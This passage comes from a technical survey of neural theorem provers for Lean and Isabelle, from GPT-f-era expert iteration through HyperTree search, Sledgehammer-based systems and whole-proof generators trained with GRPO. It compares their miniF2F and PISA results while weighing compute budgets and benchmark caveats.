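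The practice statements came from three sources. About 25,000 were mathlib theorems, which the prover attempted once per round. Another 5,600 were inequalities that a program generated by combining textbook inequalities to a chosen depth, from 0 to 6. The last 327 were exercises, mostly from books for school contests, that Polu and colleagues formalised by hand. The prover attempted each of these exercises eight times per round.

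The reported rise on miniF2F is from 29.2% to 36.6%, but the first figure allows 8 attempts and the second allows 64. The full results on the test half make a fairer comparison possible:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Lean GPT-f | 24.6% | 29.2% | – |
| New model before expert iteration | 25.9% | 31.1% | 33.6% |
| After practice on mathlib only | 27.2% | 33.0% | 35.2% |
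| After practice on all three sets | 29.6% | 34.5% | 36.6% |

With 8 attempts per problem, the share of problems solved rose from 29.2% to 34.5%, but nearly two points of that gain came before expert iteration began. The new model had different pre-training and a newer copy of mathlib, and it could try twice as many tactics in each attempt. With 64 attempts, expert iteration added 3.0 points, or about seven of the 244 problems.

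Ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system, gave stronger evidence for expert iteration. Polu and colleagues compared it with a run that kept searching but never retrained the model. Expert iteration proved more validation theorems from mathlib, even after they adjusted for its extra computation by extrapolating the search-only run's curve. On the inequalities of depth 6, expert iteration proved only 6 of 800, but search alone proved none, and the model had seen no human proof at that depth.

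The length predictor seems to have helped mainly on the kind of problem it was trained on. Adding it, along with the first batch of machine-found proofs, raised the one-attempt score on mathlib's validation theorems from 46.7% to 56.3%, but the score on miniF2F's validation half rose only from 28.4% to 28.5%.

The full run took about 2,000 GPU-days on Nvidia A100s. Polu and colleagues thought the main weakness was that their models could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps of reasoning. They also briefly tried larger models. These did better on a single attempt, but a smaller model given more attempts often outperformed them for the same amount of computation.

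### HyperTree Proof Search

Best-first search can jump from one half-finished proof to another, and its score doesn't reflect how much work is left in each. Lample and colleagues, mostly at Meta, designed a search that is based on the structure of proofs and takes the remaining work into account.

To prove a goal, the prover needs only one tactic that works, but a tactic works only if the prover can then prove every subgoal it creates. Computer scientists call this an AND/OR tree, with "or" between the tactics for a goal and "and" between the subgoals of a tactic. In the example with n + k ≤ m + k, the prover may choose `cases k` or `induction k`. If it chooses `induction k`, it has to prove both the case k = 0 and the induction step.

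HyperTree Proof Search therefore selects a whole partial proof at a time. Starting from the theorem, it chooses one tactic for each goal and follows all the resulting subgoals until it reaches goals it has not yet expanded. The choice follows a formula from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go. Apart from a correction for searches running in parallel, the prover picks the tactic t for goal g with the highest

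Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t)).

P(t | g) is the model's probability for tactic t at goal g, N(g, t) is the number of times the search has chosen t there, and N(g) is the total for all tactics at that goal. Q(g, t) is the average value found when the search chose t, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. Each tactic gets a bonus proportional to its probability, and the bonus shrinks as the search tries that tactic more often.

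The prover then expands all the open goals of the partial proof and gives each one a value. A proved goal gets 1 and a goal with no working tactic gets 0. For the rest, a second predictor, the critic, estimates the chance of finding a proof. The value of any goal higher up is the product of the values of its subgoals.

Suppose a tactic splits the theorem into goals X and Y. X splits further into one goal already proved (value 1) and one that the critic rates at 0.1, while Y leads to a single goal rated at 0.5. X then has the value 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, Y has 0.5, and the theorem has 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If one earlier visit to this tactic gave 0.15, its Q is now the average, 0.10. A single subgoal with a very low value is enough to steer the search towards other tactics.

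Multiplying the values assumes that the subgoals succeed or fail independently, an assumption Lample and colleagues made for simplicity. If two subgoals need the same difficult lemma, a prover that can prove one can probably prove the other, so the product underestimates the chance of proving both.

They also replaced the rounds of expert iteration with online training. Many provers search at once and send their results to machines that keep training the model, and the provers fetch the latest version every five minutes. The model learns tactics only from the smallest proof found for a statement, which in Lean means the one that runs fastest. In tests on a simplified set of mathematical identities, the model proved 78.1% of statements at least once during training when it learned from the smallest proofs of all solved goals, and 40.6% when it learned from every proof found. Removing the critic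 lowered the 78.1% to 65.6%.

The Lean results below are for miniF2F's test half with 64 attempts. Evariste is the name of Lample and colleagues' prover.

| Prover | Practice problems besides mathlib | A100 days | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evariste, no online training | none | 50 | 35.3% |
| Polu and colleagues | inequalities and 327 exercises | 2,000 | 36.6% |
| Evariste, one day | 327 exercises | 230 | 38.9% |
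| Evariste, seven days | 327 exercises | 1,620 | 40.6% |
| Evariste, final version | miniF2F's validation half | 1,360 | 41.0% |

After one day, Evariste had surpassed the earlier prover using about a ninth as much GPU time. The GPU figures exclude CPUs, though, and each of Evariste's 200 provers ran Lean on 48 CPU cores. Without a set of machine-generated theorems in its training data, the final version scored 38.5%, so that data, rather than the new search, accounts for more than half of its 4.4-point lead over Polu and colleagues.

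The same work also reports two higher figures, 58.6% of miniF2F's validation half and 42.5% of the 327 exercises, but Evariste had trained on those statements, and both figures count any problem it proved at least once during training.

### Looking up library facts

All these models relied on lemma names learned in training, so they could only guess the name of a lemma that did not appear in the training proofs. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) added a search of the library, much as a hammer selects facts before calling a symbolic prover.

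One example used to illustrate the prover ReProver is the theorem that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. Partway through the proof, the goal contains the remainder of a number divided by itself, and the library has a lemma, `mod_self`, that this remainder is 0. ReProver turns the proof state and every available lemma or definition into lists of numbers, then picks the 100 entries whose lists are closest in direction to the state's. It adds their text to the proof state and cuts the result to a fixed length before the model writes its tactic.

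Yang and colleagues narrowed the search by analysing the library's files. A proof can only use facts that appear earlier in the same file or in imported files, which reduces the candidates from about 130,000 to 33,000 on average. They also trained the retriever to distinguish the right fact from others in the same file, which it had often confused.

ReProver proved 51.2% of held-out mathlib theorems in one attempt of up to ten minutes, compared with 47.6% for the same design without retrieval. The gain may be modest partly because the retriever's first ten results included only 38% of the facts used in the human proofs.

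Using a stricter test changed the scores much more than adding retrieval did. Library files often contain runs of near-identical theorems, so a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. When Yang and colleagues required every test proof to use at least one fact that no training proof had used, ReProver fell to 26.3% and the version without retrieval to 23.2%. Earlier scores on randomly split libraries, including GPT-f's, are therefore probably too high as a measure of how well a prover handles unfamiliar theorems.

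ReProver scored 26.5% on miniF2F at pass@1, slightly above the 25.9% of Polu and colleagues' model before expert iteration. It had 299 million parameters and was trained for five days on a single GPU. Yang and colleagues were the first group with a language-model prover to release their code, data and model. They also found that the existing tool for connecting models to Lean rejected 21.1% of correct human proofs, while theirs rejected 1.4%, so some early Lean results may have been too low.

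### Larger models and more practice problems

By 2024 researchers had much larger open models to start from and far more statements to train them on, many produced by autoformalisation. The basic format hardly changed: InternLM2-StepProver, the 7-billion-parameter prover in *LEAN-GitHub* (2024), still took a goal as input and generated a tactic, as GPT-f had. The model in *Lean-STaR* (2024) also generated a short passage of reasoning before each tactic.

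Wu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *InternLM2.5-StepProver*, used more than 20,000 processor-days for expert iteration on Lean-Workbook, a large collection of contest-style problems. They trained a critic to pick out the easier unsolved problems for further attempts and to guide the search towards deeper proofs. The prover reached 65.9% on miniF2F, but it had proved or disproved only 17.0% of the problems in Lean-Workbook-Plus, so most of them gave it no proofs to train on.

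*HunyuanProver* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter Tencent model that translated many ordinary-language problems into Lean for training and likewise used critics to guide its search. It scored 68.4%.

Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) asked in *BFS-Prover* whether the critics were necessary. Their prover, developed mainly at ByteDance, returned to plain best-first search, except that its score divides the sum of log-probabilities by L^α, where L is the number of tactics so far and α is between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives GPT-f's rule, and α = 1 gives the average log-probability per tactic.

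If one state is reached by a single tactic with probability 0.3, and another by four tactics with probability 0.7 each, GPT-f's rule scores them −1.20 and −1.43, so the prover expands the first state. With α = 0.5, the value Xin and colleagues used for their main result, the scores are −1.20 and −0.71, so the prover expands the second.

The model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained on mathematics, and went through ten rounds of expert iteration on about 900,000 statements. In each round, Xin and colleagues first removed the statements the model could prove using only its most confident tactics. They did not train on those proofs, so that easy problems would not dominate the data. Average proof length rose from 10.2 tactics in an early round to 16.7 in a later one. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign of growing ability, but removing easy statements would also have raised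 the average.

The table compares these provers on the test half of miniF2F. The budget is the largest number of tactics a prover may try on one problem, which is the number of attempts times the states expanded per attempt times the tactics per state.

| Prover | Attempts × states × tactics | Budget | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean GPT-f, 2021 | 8 × 128 × 16 | 16,384 | 29.2% |
| Polu and colleagues, 2022 | 64 × 512 × 8 | 262,144 | 36.6% |
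| InternLM2.5-StepProver, 2024 | 256 × 600 × 32 | 4,915,200 | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver, 2024 | 600 × 400 × 8 | 1,920,000 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover, 2025 | 64 × 600 × 2 | 76,800 | 65.0% |
| BFS-Prover, 2025 | 2,048 × 600 × 2 | 2,457,600 | 70.8% |

BFS-Prover's highest reported score, 72.95%, combines proofs from searches with three values of α, so its total budget was larger than the budget in any table row for that prover.

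With 64 attempts, BFS-Prover scored 28 points more than Polu and colleagues' model while trying less than a third as many tactics. Each tactic took more computation to generate because the model was about nine times as large, but total computation was perhaps two or three times as great, far too little to explain the gap. Most of the improvement must have come from training, and some from Lean 4 and a larger mathlib. BFS-Prover's model was trained on much more mathematics before it was trained on any Lean, and its training included proof attempts on nearly thirty times as many statements.

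These results show that a prover can reach about 70% without a critic, but they don't show that critics are useless. *HunyuanProver* reports that an explicitly trained critic improved its search. The three provers from 2024 and 2025 also differ in their base models and training data, which could easily account for a difference of two or three points between them. A critic also adds computation that the budgets above leave out. Xin and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles the number of model calls.

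They also tried training on failures. From the same proof state, they paired a tactic that led to a proof with one that Lean rejected, and trained the model to prefer the first. The score rose from 70.4% to 70.8% at 2,048 attempts, but repeated runs of the same model varied by three or four points, so this gain is weak evidence that the training helped.

Work on better search has continued. *LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving Hinges on Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) varies the number of tactics kept at each state as the search proceeds. *Reap* (2026) uses a lightweight model to study Monte Carlo search, the family of methods behind AlphaZero.

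However, searching more with the same model improves results only slightly. Between 64 and 2,048 attempts, each doubling of the number of attempts raised BFS-Prover's score by about 1.2 points. At that rate, going from 70.8% to 90% would take about 16 more doublings, or roughly 65,000 times as much computation.

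## Isabelle provers that combine language models with Sledgehammer

While researchers using Lean worked on better search and more training data, several groups using Isabelle left part of each proof to Sledgehammer. A language model can often guess the overall argument, such as an induction or a useful intermediate claim, but it is bad at picking the few facts a proof needs out of a huge library, which Sledgehammer does well. *Exploiting Instantiations from Paramodulation Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (2025) gives an example in which Sledgehammer narrows 512 facts to two.

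### Thor

Thor, built by Jiang and colleagues, was the first prover to divide the work in this way. The Archive of Formal Proofs has more than 200,000 theorems, and a language model of 2022 could not always read even 300 candidate facts and their definitions at once. Steps that the team's model wrote using selected library facts advanced the proof only 1.9% of the time, compared with 28.2% for steps without such facts.

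Jiang and colleagues edited the model's training proofs to teach it when to call Sledgehammer. At each proof state in a human proof, they checked whether Sledgehammer could finish the goal. If it could, they replaced the human's step with a marker for calling Sledgehammer. They then trained the model on the edited proofs, much as GPT-f had been trained on ordinary ones. During a search, whenever the model writes the marker instead of a tactic, Thor runs Sledgehammer for up to 30 seconds.

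Running Sledgehammer on every proof step takes a lot of processor time. A program can instead find the steps that Sledgehammer generated by searching for `metis`, `meson` and `smt`, three proof methods that occur only in those steps.

Thor proved a lemma that neither its language model nor Sledgehammer could prove alone. The lemma concerns weight-balanced trees, a data structure used in programming, and states that deleting the largest element of a non-empty tree reduces the tree's size by one. The model chose an induction and simplified the resulting cases, and Sledgehammer closed a remaining goal.

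| Prover | PISA | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Solved by at least one of the two | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

The third row gives the score for running the two tools separately and pooling their proofs. Thor beat that score by 8.2 points on PISA but by only 2.4 points, or six problems, on miniF2F, where library lemmas matter less. On PISA, Thor's advantage over the language model alone was largest for theorems whose human proofs used many facts.

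Jiang and colleagues also trained a version on the unedited proofs, so that the model learned which facts to name as well as when to call Sledgehammer. It scored 55.4% on PISA, slightly below the standard version, which suggests that learning to name facts did not help.

On miniF2F, Thor matched the 29.6% that Polu and colleagues had reached in Lean with one attempt per problem after expert iteration. Thor also used far less computation. All its experiments took an estimated total of 1,160 hours on an eight-core TPU machine (TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks), while the full Lean run had taken about 48,000 GPU-hours.

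### Practice problems translated by a model

Polu and colleagues had formalised 327 practice exercises by hand. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* describes an attempt to formalise problems with a language model instead. The researchers gave a few English problems and their Isabelle versions to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, and asked it to translate others. They checked 150 translations by hand and found 38 (25.3%) perfect.

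One problem Codex translated correctly, from the 1987 IMO, asks for a proof that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex wrote a theorem that assumes such a function exists and concludes "False". It failed on a problem about a linear function because it made up an Isabelle name for the concept, but it translated the problem correctly after the researchers added an example about a line to the prompt.

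Translating one in four problems correctly would be too low a success rate for building a benchmark, but it may be good enough for training. If Codex mistranslates a problem into a different true statement, Thor can still prove it and Isabelle still checks the proof, so the model learns from a valid proof even though the problem has changed.

Codex translated 3,908 problems from the MATH training set, and 3,363 of the translations were syntactically correct. Thor proved 782 of them in the first round of expert iteration and 1,011 in the second. Thor's score on the miniF2F test problems rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after one round and 35.2% after two. More than half of miniF2F comes from MATH, so some of the gain may come from practice on the same style of problem.

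### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

Thor learned to write proofs from formal proofs, which are scarce. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, a team that overlapped with Thor's, wanted to use the far larger supply of proofs in ordinary language. Their method has three stages:

1. **Draft.** A person or a language model writes an ordinary proof.
2. **Sketch.** Codex turns the draft into an Isabelle outline that states the intermediate claims and leaves a gap where each claim's proof should be.
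3. **Prove.** Symbolic tools try to fill every gap. If one stays open, the attempt fails.

Codex needed no extra training. Its prompt contained three worked examples, drawn from 20 that the team wrote by hand. In the examples, each sentence of the draft appears as a comment just before the Isabelle lines that express it.

The first problem of the 1959 IMO shows how the stages fit together. The task is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n, which means that the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the numerator and denominator is 1. Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text, wrote the draft, which uses Euclid's algorithm. Subtracting 14n + 3 from 21n + 4 leaves 7n + 1, and subtracting 7n + 1 twice from 14n + 3 leaves 1. Any number that divides both 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 must therefore divide 1.

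Codex turned this into the claims on the left, and the symbolic tools supplied the commands on the right:

| Claim in the sketch | Command that filled the gap |
|---|---|
| 21n + 4 = 1·(14n + 3) + 7n + 1 | `auto` |
| 14n + 3 = 2·(7n + 1) + 1 | `auto` |
| gcd(7n + 1, 1) = 1 | `auto` |
| gcd(21n + 4, 14n + 3) = 1 | `smt`, with a dozen facts |
| The original statement | `blast` |

The general simplification tactic `auto` is enough for the first three claims. The fourth is harder because it needs facts about how the gcd behaves when one adds a multiple of one number to the other. Minerva's draft assumes these facts, as a student's proof would, and Codex did not have to supply their Isabelle names because Sledgehammer found the facts.

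The method failed on this problem when it started from the human-written proof. Jiang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes leave steps too large for the symbolic tools, and that a model's many different drafts are more likely to include one with manageable steps.

To fill a gap, the system tries 11 standard tactics for up to 10 seconds each, then Sledgehammer for up to 120 seconds. Even without a language model, adding these tactics raises Sledgehammer's score on the miniF2F test problems from 10.4% to 20.9%, so 20.9% is the right baseline for judging what the drafts and sketches add.

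| Method, with up to 100 attempts where Codex is used | miniF2F test |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer and 11 tactics, no language model | 20.9% |
| Complete proofs from Codex, human drafts, no hammer | 30.3% |
| Sketches without a draft | 34.0% |
| Drafts by Codex | 35.3% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 8 billion parameters | 35.3% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 62 billion | 37.7% |
| Drafts by Minerva, 540 billion | 38.9% |
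| Drafts by people | 39.3% |

The largest Minerva model came within one problem of the human drafts, and with 200 sketches per problem it led 98 to 97. Minerva had the advantage of varied drafts, whereas Codex had to sketch repeatedly from the single human draft for each problem. Making Minerva almost nine times as large solved only three more test problems, which suggests that draft quality was no longer the main obstacle.

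An accepted formal proof is poor evidence that the English draft behind it is sound. Jiang and colleagues read 50 Minerva drafts that had led to a checked Isabelle proof and found mistakes in 21 of them, including five nonsensical drafts that just restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases, the final proof used little of the draft because the symbolic tools could find a proof without it. In the other eight, Codex dropped or corrected the bad step.

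### Later scores on miniF2F

Most later Isabelle systems tested on miniF2F kept the sketch-and-hammer scheme and changed one part of it. *Decomposing the Enigma* (2023) organises the worked examples in the prompt around subgoals. *LEGO-Prover* (2023) raised the best score from 45.5% to 50.0% by letting the system reuse its own lemmas. Before writing a proof, ChatGPT proposes lemmas that might help, and the system looks for similar ones in a library of lemmas that Isabelle has already checked. In a separate process, ChatGPT rewrites stored lemmas into more general forms. The library grew to more than 20,000 lemmas.

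LEGO-Prover made 100 attempts per problem, the same number as Draft, Sketch, and Prove, but used more computation than the attempt count suggests. It ran eight processes to improve the library for every three that wrote proofs. The library processes also had access to the formal statements of the benchmark problems, so some of their work was tailored to the benchmark.

When a proof attempt fails, Lyra sends Isabelle's error messages to GPT-4 for the next attempt. It also replaces failed proof commands with other tools. SubgoalXL fine-tunes a smaller model to write proofs organised by subgoals. POETRY, the prover in *Proving Theorems Recursively*, searches step by step and completes a proof's outline before trying to fill the gaps.

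*ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix a weakness of proof sketches. Sledgehammer cannot fill the gaps if a sketch is too coarse, but adding detail can introduce steps that are badly stated or harder to prove than the theorem. The system therefore has the model write a full proof and finds the right level of detail afterwards. It replaces each part that Isabelle rejects with a gap and calls symbolic tools to fill it. If they fail, it deletes the whole surrounding block and tries to prove that block's claim directly. If that fails too, it repeats the process with the next enclosing block.

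Suppose a proof derives claim A from two smaller claims, and the symbolic tools cannot prove the second. ProofAug drops both and runs the tools on A directly. Sometimes Isabelle's automation can prove A easily even though a person would need several lines to explain it.

| System | Language model | Attempts per problem | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove | Codex | 100 | 39.3% |
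| POETRY | 1.3 billion parameters | 1 search | 42.2% |
| LEGO-Prover | ChatGPT | 100 | 50.0% |
| Lyra | GPT-4 | 200 | 51.2% |
| SubgoalXL | 8 billion parameters | 16,384 | 56.1% |
| Draft, Sketch, and Prove, rerun in 2025 | 7 billion parameters | 100 | 49.2% |
| ProofAug | 7 billion parameters | 100 | 52.5% |
| ProofAug, all variants pooled | 7 billion parameters | about 1,400 | 61.9% |

The most informative row is Liu and colleagues' rerun of Draft, Sketch, and Prove. They used a newer open model, different prompts and a different Isabelle set-up, and gained almost ten points without changing the basic method. Much of the apparent progress between 2022 and 2024 may therefore have come from better language models. ProofAug itself added 7.8 points with one attempt per problem (36.5% against 28.7%) and 3.3 points with 100 attempts.

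The 61.9% figure is generous because it counts every problem solved by any prompt or setting that Liu and colleagues tried during the project. They then corrected faulty problem statements and reached 66.0%, using up to 2,100 queries per problem in total.

### Scores on Isabelle's own library

Two successors to Thor improved on Thor's 57.0% on PISA. Baldur uses a fine-tuned version of Minerva to write whole proofs and a second model to repair failed ones using Isabelle's error messages. Combined with Thor, it proved 65.7% with 64 attempts. Magnushammer takes over fact selection with a neural network trained to match proof states with the facts that help prove them. Thor reached 71.0% with Magnushammer.

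The highest PISA score in these comparisons comes from Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *IsaMini*. They suspected that Isar, the language people use to write Isabelle proofs, was limiting models' performance. Isar imitates mathematical English, so it is full of connecting words and references such as "this". The pairs "moreover … ultimately" and "also … finally" mean nearly the same in English, but in Isar "moreover … ultimately" collects facts for later use, while "also … finally" chains together relations such as inequalities.

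Xu and colleagues designed a smaller language, MiniLang, that refers to facts by name and leaves most subgoals to an improved Sledgehammer. The model can suggest facts to use or avoid, and Sledgehammer ignores any that don't exist. A translation program converted about 85% of the archive's proofs into MiniLang for training.

| Language the model writes | 1 attempt | 8 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Isar | 40.2% | 50.5% |
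| Isar with the improved Sledgehammer | 63.9% | 74.3% |
| MiniLang without Sledgehammer | 35.5% | 44.9% |
| MiniLang with the improved Sledgehammer | 69.1% | 79.2% |

The hammer accounts for most of the improvement. It added about 24 points to Isar, and the new language, MiniLang, added another five. Without the hammer, MiniLang did worse than Isar.

Xu and colleagues think the training data of the DeepSeek model in the table probably included the PISA proofs. Such a leak is unlikely to explain the result, because another model, Llemma, scored almost as well (68.0% and 78.9%), and its developers say they removed proofs with the names used in PISA. The comparison with Magnushammer's 71.0% is less exact, because Xu and colleagues used a newer version of the archive, which contains 2,962 of the 3,000 test theorems.

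### Why most work moved to Lean

Only 8 of the 58 recent papers in a survey by Xu and colleagues used Isabelle, although it seems better suited to this research than Lean. They count about 5.4 million lines in Isabelle's standard library and archive, compared with 1.2 million in mathlib, and Lean had no hammer as mature as Sledgehammer.

Leading members of the Isabelle community, and researchers who had switched to Lean, had two main complaints when asked what had gone wrong. The first was the lack of software for running many Isabelle sessions at once from a machine-learning program, a serious handicap for expert iteration, which may need to check millions of attempts. The second was Isar, Isabelle's proof language. In SubgoalXL, 76% of failures were syntax errors, so most failed attempts ended before Isabelle could check the mathematics.

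These were informal conversations, reported by people proposing a replacement for Isar, so they don't show how much each complaint mattered. The popularity of contest problems probably contributed too. Of the 46 papers since 2024 that Xu and colleagues classified, 30 dealt only with competition problems. The archive's many software verification proofs are of little use for these.

Isabelle results are also hard to reproduce. Sledgehammer has a time limit, so it may find a proof on one run and miss it on the next, and Liu and colleagues warn that anyone repeating their experiments needs the same processor. They also say that errors in the Isabelle version of miniF2F may be one reason Isabelle provers fell behind Lean provers. By 2025, the best Lean provers had reached nearly 90% on the benchmark.

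Researchers who moved to Lean kept several ideas from the Isabelle provers. Later Lean systems also write a proof as a sketch with gaps, but often use a language model to fill them. Autoformalised practice problems, which had first helped Thor, became the main training material for Lean provers. Liu and colleagues also built a Lean version of ProofAug, which raised the one-attempt score of a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Kimina-Prover from 44.3% to 50.4%.

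## Open models that write whole proofs and learn from the checker

In 2024, developers of Lean provers began to drop both step-by-step search and the hammer. Their models write a complete formal proof in one pass, and Lean then checks it. Baldur had already used this method, called whole-proof generation, in Isabelle. The method is simple to run at scale because the program calls Lean only once per attempt, instead of after every tactic.

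A model that writes a whole proof at once never sees the proof state, so it has to keep track of the open goals itself. If it misjudges which goals will remain after a tactic, the lines that follow are probably useless. The main remedy has been to train the model on a very large number of problems.

### From contest problems to eight million proofs

Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, set the pattern for most later work. (Huajian Xin, who led this project at the Chinese company DeepSeek, is not the Xin of BFS-Prover.) They produced their training data in four steps:

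1. They scraped 869,659 problems from online exercises, exams and contests, mostly in algebra and number theory. A 7-billion-parameter model translated them into Lean statements.
2. The same model graded the statements, and the team discarded those it rated "fair" or "poor". They also discarded statements with contradictory assumptions, which left 712,073.
3. The model wrote whole proofs of each statement and, in parallel, of its negation. It stopped as soon as Lean accepted a proof of either.
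4. As in expert iteration, the team retrained the model and repeated the process until further rounds brought little gain.

Anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so the team checked for them by asking the model to prove "False" from the assumptions alone. In one bad translation, a question about an angle came with the assumption that z² = −1 for every complex number z, and the model proved "False" by setting z = 1.

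Trying to prove a statement's negation as well saves computation. At least 20% of the statements were still wrong after filtering, and without a proof of the negation the model would use all its allowed attempts on a false statement. A proof of the negation is also valid training data.

This process produced about 8 million proofs. The trained model scored 46.3% on miniF2F's test half with 64 attempts per problem. With 65,536 attempts, about a thousand times as many, it scored 50.0%, solving nine more problems.

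Xin and colleagues tested parts of the process separately, allowing 128 attempts per problem. A model trained on mathlib's proofs scored 31.2%, and one trained on the translated problems scored 42.6%. The second model had thirteen times as much training text, so the comparison mainly shows that translation can supply far more data than the library. Training on an equal amount of data from the rejected grades gave 38.1%, so the grading helped too.

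Training on more proofs raised scores on the test half from 24.2% with 1,000 proofs to 37.7% with 100,000, but only to 40.2% with all 8 million. The additional proofs may have been too easy, or too similar to the earlier ones, to help much.

### How the checker's verdict becomes a training signal

In the process above, the model learns only from proofs that Lean accepts, but reinforcement learning also uses the rejected ones. The model writes several proofs of the same theorem, and each proof earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not. Training then makes the proofs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

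Most provers of this kind use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the reward, usually another copy of the language model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. GRPO compares each proof with the others in its group instead. If the model writes G proofs with rewards r_1, …, r_G, the advantage of proof i is

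A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes eight proofs and Lean accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct proof has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failed one −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Correct proofs out of 8 | Advantage of a correct proof | Advantage of a failed proof |
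|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

A rare success on a hard theorem therefore affects training much more than another success on an easy one. If all eight proofs succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group, so developers select theorems that the model can prove only sometimes.

Training then adjusts the model to increase the following quantity, given here in the form printed in *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which applies GRPO to the game of Go:

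J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min(ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) } ].

Here o_i is the text of proof i, |o_i| is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and θ is the model's parameters. The ratio ρ_{i,t} is the probability the current model gives to token t, divided by the probability given by the model that wrote the proof. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1.73, making a token 10% more likely raises its term from 1.73 to 1.90. The term stops growing at 2.08, when the token is 20% more likely, which limits how much one proof can change the model in a single update. The last part of the formula penalizes drifting from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

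### Reinforcement learning and search in DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) first fine-tuned a model on proofs with added comments. A larger DeepSeek model wrote comments explaining the reasoning in ordinary language, and Lean supplied others giving the proof state at various points. This taught the model to predict the proof states, which it cannot see while writing. The researchers then applied GRPO to about 4,500 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each.

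The comments also made a new kind of search possible. When Lean rejects a proof, the prover cuts it off at the first error and stores the tactics before the error as a path in a tree. It then picks a state from the tree, gives it to the model as a comment, and has the model write the rest of the proof. Complete proofs are too rare to guide the choice of states, so the prover rewards any attempt that adds at least one new state to the tree, which steers the search towards branches that still produce new states.

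The table gives scores on miniF2F's test half by the number of texts the model wrote per problem:

| Texts per problem | Fine-tuned model | After reinforcement learning | With tree search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | – |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 55.0% |
| 25,600 | 55.8% | 58.4% | 59.6% |
| 102,400 | 57.4% | 60.2% | 62.7% |

The best reported score, 63.5%, required 204,800 generated texts per problem and a mixture of two prompts. Tree search made almost no difference at 3,200 texts and added 2.5 points at 102,400. Reinforcement learning added between one and three points throughout. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. Before it, the model scored 29.7% with 128 attempts, even with three worked examples in its prompt.

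### More data without reinforcement learning

In *Goedel-Prover*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) started from the same 7-billion-parameter base model as DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 and concentrated on the data. They translated about 928,000 problems into Lean, most of them from a public collection called Numina. They used two models for this, one trained on existing Lean statements and the other on translations by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most problems therefore had two formal versions, and the team found that the wording of a statement could affect whether the prover succeeded. They used another language model to filter out versions that didn't match the original problem, which left 1.64 million statements.

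DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 wrote the first proofs, and eight rounds of expert iteration followed. A typical round over the full set consumed these resources:

| Task | Computation |
|---|---|
| Write 16 proofs for each of 1.78 million statements | 64 H100 GPUs for 6 hours |
| Check them in Lean | 8,000 CPUs for 10 hours |
| Train the model once through the data | 4 H100 GPUs for 12 hours |

The larger total includes 140,000 statements from Lean Workbook. Writing the proofs took eight times as much GPU time as training on them, and checking each proof took about ten seconds of CPU time.

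With 32 attempts, the resulting model scored 57.6% on miniF2F, compared with 50.0% for DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 after reinforcement learning. Training on more translated problems thus raised the score several times as much as reinforcement learning had. But DeepSeek's model had supplied the first set of proofs, so the new prover benefited indirectly from that reinforcement learning. It reached 64.7% on miniF2F with 25,600 attempts, and it solved 7 of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench.

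Lin and colleagues also tried adding reinforcement learning, which raised the 32-attempt score to just over 60%. The resulting models tended to rely on shortcuts and gained less from extra attempts. In contrast, Xin and colleagues had found with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that the benefit of reinforcement learning persisted as attempts increased. The two projects used different data and training settings, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

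### Reasoning at length before writing the proof

In 2025, several groups combined whole-proof generation with long reasoning in ordinary language. The model works through the problem, often trying and abandoning ideas, before it writes the Lean proof.

Haiming Wang, Mert Unsal and colleagues released a preview of Kimina-Prover in April 2025. They had formal proofs to train on, but no record of the reasoning that might lead to them. According to *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025), the Kimina team collected complete formal proofs and their ordinary-language counterparts, then had general-purpose models write the reasoning in between. The 72-billion-parameter preview scored 52.9% on miniF2F with one attempt, 68.9% with 32 and 80.7% with 8,192.

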